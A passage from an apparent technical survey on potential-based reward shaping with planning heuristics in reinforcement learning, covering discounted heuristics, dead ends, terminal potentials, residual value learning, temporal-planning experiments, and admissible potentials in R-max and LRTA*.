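| 40 | −h_γ | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Under φ = −h, even a step in the wrong direction earns a positive reward at a distance of 20. Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that negative potentials generally have this flaw. The shaping term is positive whenever the potential falls by less than (1 − γ)|φ(s)|/γ.

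None of this changes the optimal policy. Suppose the agent is 20 steps from the goal, γ = 0.9 and φ = −h*. With shaping, doing nothing forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while walking to the goal earns 11.2. Without shaping, the two values are −10 and −8.8, so the gap is 1.2 in both cases. As with any loop, the delay to later rewards offsets the bonus.

This comparison depends on correctly discounted returns over long runs, but a learner often has only short or badly weighted evidence. Without discounting, walking to the goal earns 1.9 on the first step, 1.8 on the second, and so on down to 0 on the last, for a total of 19, while standing still for 40 steps earns 40. A learner whose values all start at 0 will also raise its estimate of any action that earns a positive reward. If it tries standing still first, it may keep doing so until a random choice leads to something better.

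Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this bonus was the cause when three of their ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the 5 × 5 view never learned the wall task. Their potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. Standing still at the starting distance therefore added 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the limit of 324 steps, whereas the task's own reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. PPO uses single-step rewards, short sums of them and a normalised reward scale, so the theorem's guarantee about the full discounted return does not directly apply to it. In the three failed runs, the undiscounted reward totalled 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal.

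They tested the explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding a constant c lowers the reward of each ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and that of the last step by c, so the agent was now penalized for standing still. Two of ten runs still never learned, and looping in the final tests was about as common as before, so the do-nothing bonus is not enough to explain the failures. This evidence is limited, however, because the constant also made the step into the goal less rewarding, and there were only ten runs.

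No experiment covered here isolates the benefit of h_γ either. Gehring and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999999, at which the discounted form of an estimate of 40 differs from 40 by less than 0.001. The argument for using h_γ at ordinary discount factors is sound, but it therefore rests on algebra alone.

As the last row of the table shows, the conversion shrinks all differences between actions in proportion to γ^h. With γ = 0.9 and 40 steps to go, the penalty for a wasted action is only 0.015, which noise in a neural network's predictions could easily hide. At h = 1/(1 − γ), the penalty is still a little over a third of a full step penalty, so a suitable discount factor makes 1/(1 − γ) at least comparable to the length of the task's plans.

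### Infinite estimates

If a state is a dead end even under delete relaxation, its cost estimate h is infinite and its potential φ = −h is −∞. The shaping reward is then −∞ for a step into such a state and undefined (−∞ + ∞) for a step from one such state to another. Gradient-based training breaks down in both cases.

As h grows, γ^h tends to 0, so h_γ tends to 1/(1 − γ) and never exceeds it. Setting h_γ to this limit at recognised dead ends gives φ = −1/(1 − γ), which is the exact discounted value of a dead end, because an agent that can never reach the goal receives −1 at every step forever. Stepping into the dead end from a state with estimate h earns −γ^h/(1 − γ), and every later step earns 0. With γ = 0.9 and h = 5, that first step earns −5.9.

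The bound keeps shaped rewards finite, but it becomes very large when the discount factor is close to 1. At γ = 0.999999 it is 1,000,000, so a step from an ordinary state into a recognised dead end gets a shaped reward of roughly −1,000,000, while other shaped rewards are around −2 to 1. A network trained on rewards of such different sizes would have trouble with the small differences that matter elsewhere.

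Brugnara and colleagues use the step-penalty reward with γ = 1 and have no such bound, so they choose a finite penalty by hand, replacing an infinite heuristic value with 100, 150 or 200, depending on the domain. Each value equals the maximum length of a training run in that domain, which makes a dead end look about as bad as a goal that takes the longest possible run to reach. They also describe a stricter alternative, in which the agent receives the dead-end penalty and the run ends as soon as the heuristic is infinite. Both treatments assume that a state with an infinite value really is a dead end, which is true under delete relaxation. A dead end with a finite estimate gets an ordinary potential, so the agent has to learn from experience that it is a dead end.

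### Actions with different costs

The formula for h_γ assumes that every action costs 1. If costs vary and the reward is minus the action's cost, a plan's total cost no longer determines its discounted value, because the order of the actions matters. With γ = 0.9, a plan whose two actions cost 20 and then 1 has a discounted cost of 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9. In the opposite order, the discounted cost is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Both plans have h = 21, for which the formula gives h_γ = 8.9, and at this discount factor h_γ is never more than 10 for any h.

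Discounting can reverse the planner's ranking of plans. A plan whose actions cost 1 and then 21 has a higher total cost than one whose actions cost 20 and then 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, though, the first plan's discounted cost is 19.9 and the second's is 20.9, so an optimal agent would choose the first. With unit costs this can't happen, because a shorter plan always has a lower discounted cost.

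The theorem still holds for any potential, but the potential no longer exactly matches V*. One way to restore the match is to treat an action of cost c as c unit steps. The action then has a discounted cost of (1 − γ^c)/(1 − γ), and everything after it is discounted by γ^c, including the next state's potential. The discounted cost of a plan then depends only on its total cost, so the formula for h_γ is exact again. Gehring and colleagues avoid the problem by training on domains with unit costs.

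### Scale

Multiplying a potential by any constant k leaves the optimal policy unchanged but changes the rewards the learner receives. Under φ = −k·h_γ with a perfect heuristic, each optimal step earns k − 1, and an action that changes nothing earns −1 + k(1 − γ^h). With k = 0.5, optimal steps earn −0.5 because the heuristic cancels only half the step penalty. With k = 2, optimal steps earn 1, but at γ = 0.9 doing nothing also earns a positive reward when the goal is seven or more steps away. The step penalty makes k = 1 the natural scale, since the heuristic and the reward then measure cost in the same units.

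A task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere needs a different conversion. An optimal plan of h* steps then has value γ^(h*−1), so Brugnara and colleagues use γ^(h−1) as the heuristic's contribution to the value. Since −h_γ equals (γ^h − 1)/(1 − γ), the two conversions differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and they rank states identically. The constant matters at the goal, where h_γ is automatically 0 but γ^(h−1) would be 1/γ, so one has to set that value to 0 explicitly.

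Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential's scale from the shaped reward for the final step. If all values start at 0, a step into the goal should earn a positive shaped reward, and a step into any other terminal state a negative one. Terminal states have potential 0, so a final step from s earns its ordinary reward minus φ(s). If the ordinary reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for reaching any other terminal state, the potential must therefore lie between 0 and 1. Their 2026 method, which learns a potential from a vision language model's judgements, keeps it below 0.9 for this reason. Multiplying γ^(h−1) by 0.9 would have the same effect. With a perfect heuristic, optimal steps would still earn 0 until the last one, which would earn 0.1.

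For the step-penalty reward, no scale meets both requirements. The last step has an ordinary reward of −1 whether or not it ends at the goal, so φ(s) would have to be both below and above −1. If runs can end somewhere other than the goal, a negative potential such as −h makes any ending far from the goal look attractive.

### Where a run may end

Grześ works out what happens to the theorem when a run stops at a state s_N after N steps. The potentials in between cancel as in an endless run, so if U is the original return, the shaped return is

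U + γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

The term φ(s₀) is harmless as before. But γ^N φ(s_N) depends on where and when the run stops, and the agent's actions decide both.

His counterexample has one state with potential 0 and two actions, each leading to a different terminal state. The first terminal state gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second action. With shaping, the first action is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically any discount factor in use does.

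The remedy is to set φ(s_N) = 0 for whichever state ends the run. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. The final shaping reward then cancels any gains or losses accumulated from changes in potential along the way. Grześ recalls in the slides for the paper that his doctoral thesis proposed a different rule, which set the shaping reward for the last step to 0. That rule fails because the sum then ends one step earlier, at γ^(N−1)φ(s_(N−1)), so the potentials of the states just before the terminal ones can distort the choice in the same way.

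Goal states of a planning task meet the condition automatically, because h = 0 there and so both −h and −h_γ are 0. Grześ also shows that any goal potential is safe if it is the same for all goals, but his proof covers undiscounted tasks in which every run reaches a goal. With discounting, a goal potential of C adds γ^N·C to the return, an amount that depends on the number of steps N the agent takes. A strongly negative C would reward the agent for reaching a goal late or never.

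Setting φ to 0 at other terminal states preserves the optimal policy but can encourage bad endings during training. When the potential is negative, any step that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward of −φ(s). In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task with the straight-line potential, a step into lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 from shaping, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. During the first 500,000 training steps with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes with this potential ended in lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. The discounted total of shaping rewards is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the better choice in the long run, but the agents took longer to learn this.

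### Time limits and dead ends

Training runs usually have a time limit, and a planning agent that runs out of time has not reached a goal. Suppose γ = 1, φ = −h, and two runs of 200 steps start from a state with h = 50. One ends at h = 1 and the other at h = 50, and both have an original return of −200. If the last state keeps its potential, the shaped returns are −200 + 50 − 1 = −151 and −200 + 50 − 50 = −200. The first run's higher return is helpful, but shaping now favours some policies over others that were equal under the 200-step limit.

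If the last state gets potential 0, both runs return −150, which restores the original tie. However, the final step now earns 49 from a state with h = 50 and only 1 from a state with h = 2. The shaping reward lost through lack of progress is returned all at once at the end, and a learner can easily be misled into seeking it.

Müller and Kudenko observed this in an agent learning to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, a limit of 250 steps per episode and γ = 0.95. To cancel the step penalty, they added a constant of about −20 to the potential, except at terminal states and where the time limit ended an episode. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly. In others it kept returning to a state where the time limit had ended an earlier episode, and did not learn the task within the training budget.

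Alternatively, the learner can treat the time limit as an interruption rather than an ending. It keeps φ(s_N) and adds its own estimate of the return that would have followed, a technique called bootstrapping. The future shaped return from s_N is V(s_N) − φ(s_N), so adding it, discounted by γ, to the last shaped reward cancels γφ(s_N) exactly. The accuracy of the result depends on the learner's estimate of V, which Brugnara and colleagues take from the heuristic. Gehring and colleagues end runs after 40 steps, but this limit doesn't cause the same problem because their learner updates each state from the estimated values of its immediate successors and never sums rewards over a whole run.

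Discounting can also make the leftover term small. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments it is at most about 4% of the largest potential, since 0.99^324 ≈ 0.04. With γ = 0.999999 and 40 steps, discounting would barely reduce it.

Dead ends need separate treatment because stopping there changes the task even without shaping. An agent that falls into a dead end after three steps and stops receives three penalties, while the corridor's best plan incurs nine, so failing early would beat succeeding under the step-penalty reward. Stopping omits the endless series of penalties the agent would otherwise have received, worth −γ^N/(1 − γ) at the start of the run. If a recognised dead end keeps its potential of −1/(1 − γ), the end term γ^N φ(s_N) supplies exactly this amount. Setting the potential to 0 there, as the general rule requires, is correct only if the reward already includes the omitted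 penalties.

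## Shaping, initial values and learned corrections

Shaping gives a learner the heuristic gradually, through the reward at each step. A learner that stores value estimates could instead start with the heuristic as its estimate and keep the original rewards. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011; first published in 2003), proved that the two methods are equivalent for a learner that stores its values in a table.

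### Two learners with the same updates

The proof is about Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s,a) for every state and action. After the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', it computes the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. It then adds αδ to Q(s,a). The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

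One Q-learner, the shaped learner, receives the shaped reward and starts with every Q-value at 0. A second, the initialised learner, receives the original reward and starts with Q(s,a) = φ(s) for every action a in state s.

Suppose both learners step right in the corridor, from cell 2 to cell 3, with no button pressed. Let φ = −hadd, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The hadd estimate rises from 9 to 10, so the shaped reward is −1 + 9 − 10 = −2. Both learners process this transition twice, as can happen with experience replay, before they update any value in cell 3.

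| Value of stepping right | Shaped learner | Initialised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −9 |
| After the first update | 0 + 0.5(−2 + 0 − 0) = −1 | −9 + 0.5(−1 − 10 + 9) = −10 |
| After the second update | −1 + 0.5(−2 + 0 + 1) = −1.5 | −10 + 0.5(−1 − 10 + 10) = −10.5 |

The two learners' values for stepping right both fall by 1 and then by 0.5, so they stay 9 apart. Stepping left still has its starting value, which is 0 for the shaped learner and −9 for the initialised one. The value of stepping left is therefore 1.5 higher than that of stepping right in both learners.

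To see why this always happens, suppose that the initialised learner's values equal the shaped learner's values Q(s,a) plus φ(s), as they do at the start. The initialised learner's error is then

r + γ max [Q(s',a') + φ(s')] − Q(s,a) − φ(s).

Since φ(s') is the same for every action in s', it comes out of the maximum and leaves

r + γφ(s') − φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a),

which is the shaped learner's error. Both tables change by the same amount, so the difference between them is still φ(s) after the update, and after every later one.

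This requires both learners to have the same learning rate and the same experience. They will gather the same kind of experience if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the values in a state, as most common rules do. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest value, an ε-greedy learner does the same except for occasional random actions, and a softmax learner gives higher-valued actions exponentially higher probabilities. Adding 9 to every value in a state doesn't change how any of them chooses. It would change the choices of a learner that picked actions in proportion to their values. Such a learner would take an action worth 2 twice as often as one worth 1, but if 100 were added to both values, it would take them almost equally often.

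Q-learning treats the value of a terminal state as 0, so the match also requires φ = 0 there. According to Wiewiora, the result extends to other temporal-difference methods, including those with eligibility traces.

The conditions are fairly mild for a tabular learner, although *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls them "unrealistically strict". The paper also infers from the equivalence that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, which is true only in comparison with a learner that starts at φ. Compared with an unshaped learner that starts at 0, shaping can help or hurt as much as any other change in the starting values, and much depends on whether those values are optimistic.

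Müller and Kudenko show that initial values matter even with the perfect potential φ = V*, which gives the best actions a shaped reward of 0. If all values start at 0, a best action's value stays at 0 after the learner tries it, equal to that of every untried action, so the learner may still try bad actions. If the values start slightly below 0, a best action's value rises above the rest the first time the learner tries one.

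The equivalence also means that shaping cannot guide a tabular learner's first choice of action in a state, because all actions there start with the same value. In cell 2, for example, neither learner initially prefers left over right. The heuristic affects the choice only after the learner has tried an action and seen where it leads. In a task with trillions of states, the learner seldom returns to the same state, so it can rarely use what it learned there.

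An agent with the symbolic model can work out where each action leads and compare r + γV(s') before it moves. If V starts at −hadd, stepping left from cell 2 is worth −1 − 8 = −9 and stepping right is worth −1 − 10 = −11, so the heuristic guides even the first choice. Gehring and colleagues use the model this way, which is why their agent can begin training with a reasonable policy.

### A fixed heuristic plus a learned residual

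Tasks of realistic size need a neural network instead of a table, and a network has no separate entry for each state that could be set to φ. One could first train the network to imitate the heuristic, but the imitation would be imperfect. Each later update would also change the outputs for many states, including states where the heuristic was already right.

The alternative is to split the value function into two parts,

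V(s) = φ(s) + R(s).

The planner's code computes φ, which never changes, and the network supplies the residual R. Substituting this sum into the error for V under the original reward gives

r + γV(s') − V(s) = r + γφ(s') − φ(s) + γR(s') − R(s).

The right-hand side is the error for R under the shaped reward, so training R on shaped rewards produces the same network updates as training V on the original rewards. Shaping and residual learning are therefore the same procedure here, whatever the network's architecture. The equivalence does not hold for a method such as PPO, whose policy network has no fixed part that contains the heuristic.

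The heuristic remains part of the value function after training. Gehring and colleagues use −V(s) = h_γ(s) − R(s) as the search heuristic, so the program must compute both the planning heuristic h_γ and the network's output R for every state it evaluates. Dropping the planning heuristic to save time would not work, because if it were perfect, R would be 0 everywhere and could not rank states. A badly learned residual can also make a good heuristic worse, as happened in their Logistics tests.

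The usual argument for residuals is that the heuristic already captures much of the value function's structure, so the network has less to learn. How well this argument holds depends on the heuristic. The table gives the optimal value and the exact residuals in the corridor when no button is pressed, with γ = 1 and φ = −h.

| Agent's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | −7 | −8 | −9 | −8 | −7 |
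| Residual for h+ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Residual for hadd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Residual for hmax | −2 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −2 |

In these states h+ is always 7, so its residual varies exactly as V* does and is only closer to 0. Learning the residual helps more once the agent has finished one end of the corridor, because the residual is 0 in every state from then on. With hmax, the residual varies by 4 across the row while V* varies by only 2, so correcting hmax in these five states would be harder for a network than learning the value function from scratch.

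Learned corrections to planning heuristics predate this use of reinforcement learning. *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics* (2017) describes learners trained on examples. Their inputs included the value of the FF heuristic, the number of unsatisfied goals, and the number of effects the relaxed plan had ignored. The number of ignored effects is a sensible clue to how far the relaxed plan falls short. These learners produce the whole estimate and may give FF's value little weight, whereas a learned residual is always added to the heuristic's value.

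Exact potentials are harder to find outside planning. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward language-model agents for reaching milestones while they use websites. They restate Wiewiora's equivalence but do not rely on it, because the true potential is unknown in such complex environments and practical methods give up the guarantee of policy invariance to get a usable signal. Using a planning heuristic does not require giving up this guarantee, because the heuristic is a fixed, computable function of the state.

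### Residuals in temporal planning

Brugnara and colleagues compared learning a residual with learning the whole value function, and also tested two other uses of a heuristic. Actions in temporal planning may overlap, so the planner adds events, such as the start or end of an action, one at a time and checks that some schedule satisfies all the timing constraints. A heuristic estimates how many events remain.

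They extended the method in *Synthesis of Search Heuristics for Temporal Planning via Reinforcement Learning* (Micheli and Valentini, 2021), which learns a value function from a set of problems in one domain. A planner then uses that function to search for solutions to new problems from the same domain. Training can take a long time because it happens only once per domain, and the aim is to make the later searches fast.

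Four choices distinguish the variants they tested.

The binary reward is 1 for reaching a goal, −1 at a dead end and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The optimal value of a state d events from the goal is γ^(d−1), so the planner recovers the distance as d = log_γ(V) + 1. This conversion magnifies errors in V for states far from the goal. An error of 0.01 in V shifts the estimated distance by about one event at d = 10, but by seven or eight at d = 200. With the other option, the step-penalty reward with γ = 1, which the paper calls the counting reward, the distance is −V.

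**The value at the cut-off.** When the length limit stops a training episode, the learner needs a value for the last state. The simplest choice is a constant, which is 0 for the binary reward and −50, −75 or −100 for the step penalty. But a constant gives a state one event short of the goal the same value as a hopeless one. The alternative is to use the heuristic's estimate. The network's own estimate might work in classical planning, but Brugnara and colleagues found it did not in their setting, where training never explores the search tree beyond the cut-off.

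The network learns either the whole value function or a residual on the heuristic. If the learner also uses the heuristic as the value at the cut-off, the residual's target there is 0. When the heuristic is infinite, the planner treats the state as a dead end and does not use the network.

With one queue, the planner always expands the state with the lowest value of 0.2g + 0.8h, where g is the number of events so far and h is the learned heuristic. With two queues, it alternates between one ordered by the same formula, but with the original heuristic as h, and one ordered by the learned values alone. It adds each new state to both queues and removes each expanded state from both. The original heuristic can still redirect the search if errors in the learned values mislead it.

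The heuristic was hFF throughout. The tests covered three domains:

- Kitting (725 tasks): robots collect components in a warehouse and hand over the finished kit in step with a human worker.
- MAJSP (655 tasks): moving agents carry items between machines in a job-shop scheduling problem.
- MatchCellar (575 tasks): an agent has to mend fuses while a match gives light.

Brugnara and colleagues divided each domain's tasks into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and repeated all the training once. The planner had 600 seconds and 20 GB of memory per task. Using hFF without learning, the planner solved 266 tasks in Kitting, 431 in MAJSP and 552 in MatchCellar.

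The table gives each variant's coverage after 25,000 and 100,000 training episodes, separated by a slash. "Full" means that the network learned the whole value function.

| Reward, cut-off value, network | Kitting, one queue | Kitting, two queues | MAJSP, one queue | MAJSP, two queues | MatchCellar, one queue | MatchCellar, two queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, constant, full | 676 / 710 | 572 / 655 | 504 / 582 | 640 / 630 | 424 / 456 | 564 / 570 |
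| Binary, heuristic, full | 684 / 720 | 572 / 656 | 508 / 584 | 635 / 642 | 492 / 429 | 569 / 564 |
| Binary, constant, residual | 716 / 724 | 668 / 702 | 570 / 564 | 630 / 621 | 455 / 414 | 550 / 560 |
| Binary, heuristic, residual | 724 / 722 | 669 / 718 | 534 / 560 | 621 / 617 | 476 / 504 | 552 / 556 |
| Step penalty, constant, full | 700 / 723 | 584 / 674 | 548 / 602 | 638 / 642 | 260 / 465 | 442 / 548 |
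| Step penalty, heuristic, full | 716 / 725 | 629 / 677 | 582 / 628 | 643 / 642 | 251 / 442 | 441 / 527 |
| Step penalty, constant, residual | 719 / 723 | 671 / 704 | 624 / 620 | 649 / 648 | 420 / 541 | 488 / 569 |
| Step penalty, heuristic, residual | 722 / 724 | 674 / 710 | 620 / 622 | 652 / 650 | 474 / 512 | 509 / 562 |

### Which use of the heuristic helped most

Each number is the average change in the number of tasks solved over all matching pairs of variants, including results after 50,000 episodes. These averages separate the effects of the three uses of hFF.

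| Change | Kitting | MAJSP | MatchCellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual instead of full, binary reward | +49 | −9 | −1 |
| Residual instead of full, step penalty | +32 | +20 | +69 |
| Heuristic instead of constant at the cut-off | +11 | +1 | +5 |
| Two queues instead of one | −60 | +57 | +94 |

During training with the step penalty as the reward, the residual helped most. It raised coverage in 31 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in three. With the binary reward, the residual lowered coverage in 10 of 12 comparisons in MAJSP and 8 of 12 in MatchCellar. These results do not support Brugnara and colleagues' statement that residuals did better across the spectrum. It is unclear why the reward matters so much.

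The residual's main benefit was faster learning. With the step penalty, a constant at the cut-off and one queue, the residual learner solved 624 MAJSP tasks after 25,000 episodes, while the full learner solved 602 after 100,000. In Kitting, the residual learner also reached goals much sooner during training, as expected if learning a residual amounts to receiving a dense reward. These gains came despite the extra time needed to compute hFF for every state.

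During the search itself, adding a second queue ordered by hFF made the largest difference, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. In Kitting, where hFF alone solves barely a third of the tasks, this queue wastes half of the planner's expansions. In MatchCellar, hFF alone solved 552 tasks, while the best learned heuristic with a single queue solved 541. Adding the hFF queue raised the best result to 574, but only half of the two-queue results were above 552.

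Using the heuristic at the cut-off had a small and inconsistent effect. Each split of the tasks had only two training runs, so differences of a few tasks may well be noise. The larger effects are more convincing, but they come from three domains, each with its own trained networks.

### A planner that chooses the actions

A planner can also help a learner without contributing to its rewards or values. *FF + FPG* (Buffet and Aberdeen, 2007) uses actions suggested by FF's heuristic to guide the exploration of FPG, a planner that learns a policy for tasks with uncertain action outcomes. FPG at first acts at random and improves each time it reaches the goal, so training can take very long. The guidance brings FPG to the goal sooner without changing the reward there.

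This changes which experience the learner gathers, whereas Wiewiora's two learners gather the same kind. It also means that FPG has to improve its own policy from runs that follow another one. Buffet and Aberdeen correct for the mismatch with importance sampling, which weights experience by how likely the learner's policy was to produce it, relative to the teacher's. If the teacher chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the learner would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the weight for that action is 1/9. Over ten such actions the weights multiply to about three in ten billion, so a learner that differs greatly from its teacher may learn little from a successful run.

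Micheli and Valentini's method uses a milder form of the same idea. When the learner explores, it picks each action with a probability inversely proportional to the heuristic value. If two actions lead to heuristic values of 6 and 8, their probabilities are 57% and 43%. Brugnara and colleagues reused this learning algorithm, so even their full learners probably had some help from hFF in finding goals. If so, their comparison measures what the residual adds to a learner whose exploration the heuristic already guides.

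## Admissible heuristics as optimistic potentials

For an admissible heuristic, h ≤ h*. With the step-penalty reward and γ = 1, changing the sign gives

φ(s) = −h(s) ≥ −h*(s) = V*(s).

The potential is optimistic because it is never below the optimal value. At the start of the corridor task, h+ gives a potential of −7, while the optimal value is −9.

When γ is below 1, an admissible h still gives −h_γ ≥ V*, because the discounted heuristic h_γ increases with h. The undiscounted −h can be less than V*. For example, if γ = 0.9 and h* = 10, the optimal value is −6.51. An admissible estimate of 7 gives −h = −7, which is too low, while −h_γ = −5.22 is optimistic.

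Shaping preserves the optimal policy for any potential, so the benefit of admissibility depends on how the learner explores. A Q-learner eventually recovers from a bad potential if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. But a learner that always takes the action that currently looks best may never try the action that would correct its mistake.

### A better route that the agent never tries

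Suppose the agent starts the corridor task in cell 3 instead of cell 2. The best plan goes right first and takes 8 actions, while going left first takes 10. The agent uses a model of where each action leads to pick the action with the lowest 1 + h(s'). After each step, it sets h for the state it just left to that value.

With hadd, the agent estimates 1 + 9 = 10 actions if it steps left and 1 + 11 = 12 if it steps right, so it goes left. The hadd estimates along that route happen to be exact, so the run takes the expected 10 actions and gives the agent no reason to change. It repeats this route on every later run. Even a single accidental step right wouldn't help, because the best continuation from cell 4 also looks like 11 actions.

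With h+, the estimate is 1 + 7 = 8 in both directions. If the agent happens to go left, it raises its estimate for cell 2 from 7 to 8 during the run. On the next run, the estimate is 9 for left and still 8 for right, so the agent goes right and finds the 8-action plan.

An admissible heuristic never overestimates cost, so if the agent's current route costs 10 and a better one costs 8, the estimate for the better route is at most 8. Once the agent has learned the cost of its current route, the better one must look more attractive. A pessimistic potential may suit a learner with little time, but it does not guarantee this.

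### R-max and near-optimal behaviour

In the corridor example, the agent knew the effects of its actions. R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, applies the same optimism when the agent has to learn those effects. It treats an action in a given state as unknown until the agent has tried it there m times, though one try is enough in a deterministic task. Until then, the agent plans as if the action led to an imaginary state with the highest possible value, v_max. After m tries, the agent replaces this assumption with the average reward and transition frequencies it has observed, and computes a new policy.

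The agent therefore either follows a plan whose consequences it knows well, or soon tries something unknown, which it can do only a limited number of times. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) measures how efficiently an algorithm learns by counting the time steps at which the agent's policy is worse than optimal by more than ε. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how bad each one is.

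*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) applies shaping to R-max. According to *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2009), it proves that R-max remains PAC-MDP if the potential is admissible, meaning that φ(s) is never below the optimal value.

To see where the potential enters, take a plan that passes through known states and reaches its first unknown state, s_N, after N steps. Without shaping, R-max values the plan at U + γ^N v_max, where U is the discounted reward along the way. With shaping, the potentials in between cancel as usual, and Grześ obtains

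U + γ^N [v_max + φ(s_N)] − φ(s₀).

The heuristic therefore affects exploration only at the edge of the known region. If φ were 0 at every unknown state, R-max would explore exactly as it does without shaping, no matter how informative φ was elsewhere.

Grześ concludes that admissibility is unnecessary and attributes the stricter requirement to a term that Asmuth and colleagues added by mistake. He proves that shaping preserves optimism under three conditions:

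- the potential is at least 0 at all unknown states;
- it is 0 at known terminal states;
- it may take any value at all other states.

The potential φ = −h meets the second condition because h is 0 at goals, but it fails the first at every unknown state with a positive estimate. It can still preserve optimism, which by the formula requires only v_max + φ(s_N) ≥ V*(s_N). Grześ's first condition ensures this inequality because v_max is never below V*. An admissible potential ensures it whenever v_max is at least 0. With the step-penalty reward, v_max = 0, so −h or −h_γ preserves optimism if h is admissible. A heuristic that can overestimate, such as hadd, may not preserve it.

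Adding 1/(1 − γ) to −h_γ at every non-terminal state would satisfy Grześ's first condition, even for an inadmissible heuristic, because the result, γ^h/(1 − γ), is never negative. But then every unknown state looks better than the goal. An agent that already knows a nine-step plan would still prefer to visit any unknown state within nine steps, even one with an estimate of 30 further steps. With an admissible −h_γ, it can ignore every unknown state for which the steps to get there plus h exceed nine. The relaxed conditions preserve the heuristic's ordering of states but not this pruning.

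### What the polynomial bound counts

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Strehl and colleagues bound the number of poor steps of R-max without a heuristic by

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

They then assume that the learner has an upper bound U(s,a) on the value of each action. This reduces the factor SA, the number of state-action pairs, to the number of pairs with U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε, because the learner can rule out the others in advance.

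For an agent that can predict the next state s', an admissible heuristic supplies such a bound. With a small ε, a state-action pair counts only if 1 + h(s') ≤ h*(s). The corridor has 68 pairs in which the state is unfinished and the action changes it. All 68 count with h = 0, 52 with hmax, 46 with h+, and 40 with the perfect heuristic, which leaves only the optimal actions. For example, an agent in cell 0 with no button pressed needs seven more actions. With h+, the agent can calculate that stepping right would lead to a total of at least 1 + 7 = 8, so it can rule out that step without trying it.

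An agent that can't predict the next state has only φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. As with Wiewiora's two learners, the potential therefore can't distinguish between untried actions in the same state. Because an optimistic φ(s) is at least V*(s), every state-action pair counts toward this part of the bound, which doesn't improve.

The bound is polynomial in the number of states S, but in planning S can grow exponentially with the number of facts. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁶ alone is a trillion. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative in practice. They also prove a lower bound proportional to (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ), so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on S in the worst case.

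### Admissible estimates from an incomplete model

An agent with a complete and correct symbolic model doesn't need R-max to discover what its actions do. The combination makes more sense when the agent knows only part of the model. Delete relaxation suits this case because an agent that doesn't know the delete effects can still compute h+ or hmax, and learn from experience which facts its actions delete.

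Grześ and Kudenko use a different kind of partial knowledge, the intended effect of each action. Their free space assumption, taken from real-time search, is that every move is possible and every action always has its most likely effect. A robot would plan as if there were no walls or slippery floors. They use the values computed from this model as the potential for R-max.

The agent then improves both models with the same experience. Whenever R-max learns a new state-action pair, the agent recomputes the potential and then its policy. A few unlucky observations could make the potential too pessimistic, so if a given number of episodes passes without a new pair becoming known, the algorithm adds weight to the original optimistic transitions and recomputes everything.

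Grześ and Kudenko state that the value function of the initial model is always above the true one. This is true when the details the model leaves out only make the goal harder to reach, as walls and slips usually do in navigation, but not in general. Suppose an action usually leads to a state 10 steps from the goal but has a 20% chance of leading straight to the goal. The model with only the most likely effect predicts 11 steps, while the true expected number is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. This estimate is too high, so the potential is no longer optimistic. A model that lets the agent choose the most favourable outcome would avoid this error, but its estimate would be looser.

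### Admissible starting values in real-time search

The agent that started in cell 3 was running Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), which Korf published in 1990. It looks one step ahead, moves to the next state that looks best and updates the estimate for the state it leaves. Korf proved that LRTA* always reaches the goal in a finite task with positive costs where the goal is reachable from every state. If the starting estimates are admissible and the agent breaks ties at random, the estimates also converge to their exact values along every optimal path over repeated runs.

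For unit costs, a short calculation also limits the length of the first run. Leave out actions that don't change the state. Each step from s to s' replaces h(s) by 1 + h(s'), which changes the sum of all estimates by 1 + h(s') − h(s). Over a run of N steps to the goal, the estimates of the states in between cancel, and the total change is N − h(s₀). Admissible estimates stay admissible, because 1 + h(s') for the best-looking next state is at most h*(s). The sum can therefore grow only until every estimate is exact, which gives

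N ≤ h(s₀) + the sum over all states of [h*(s) − h(s)].

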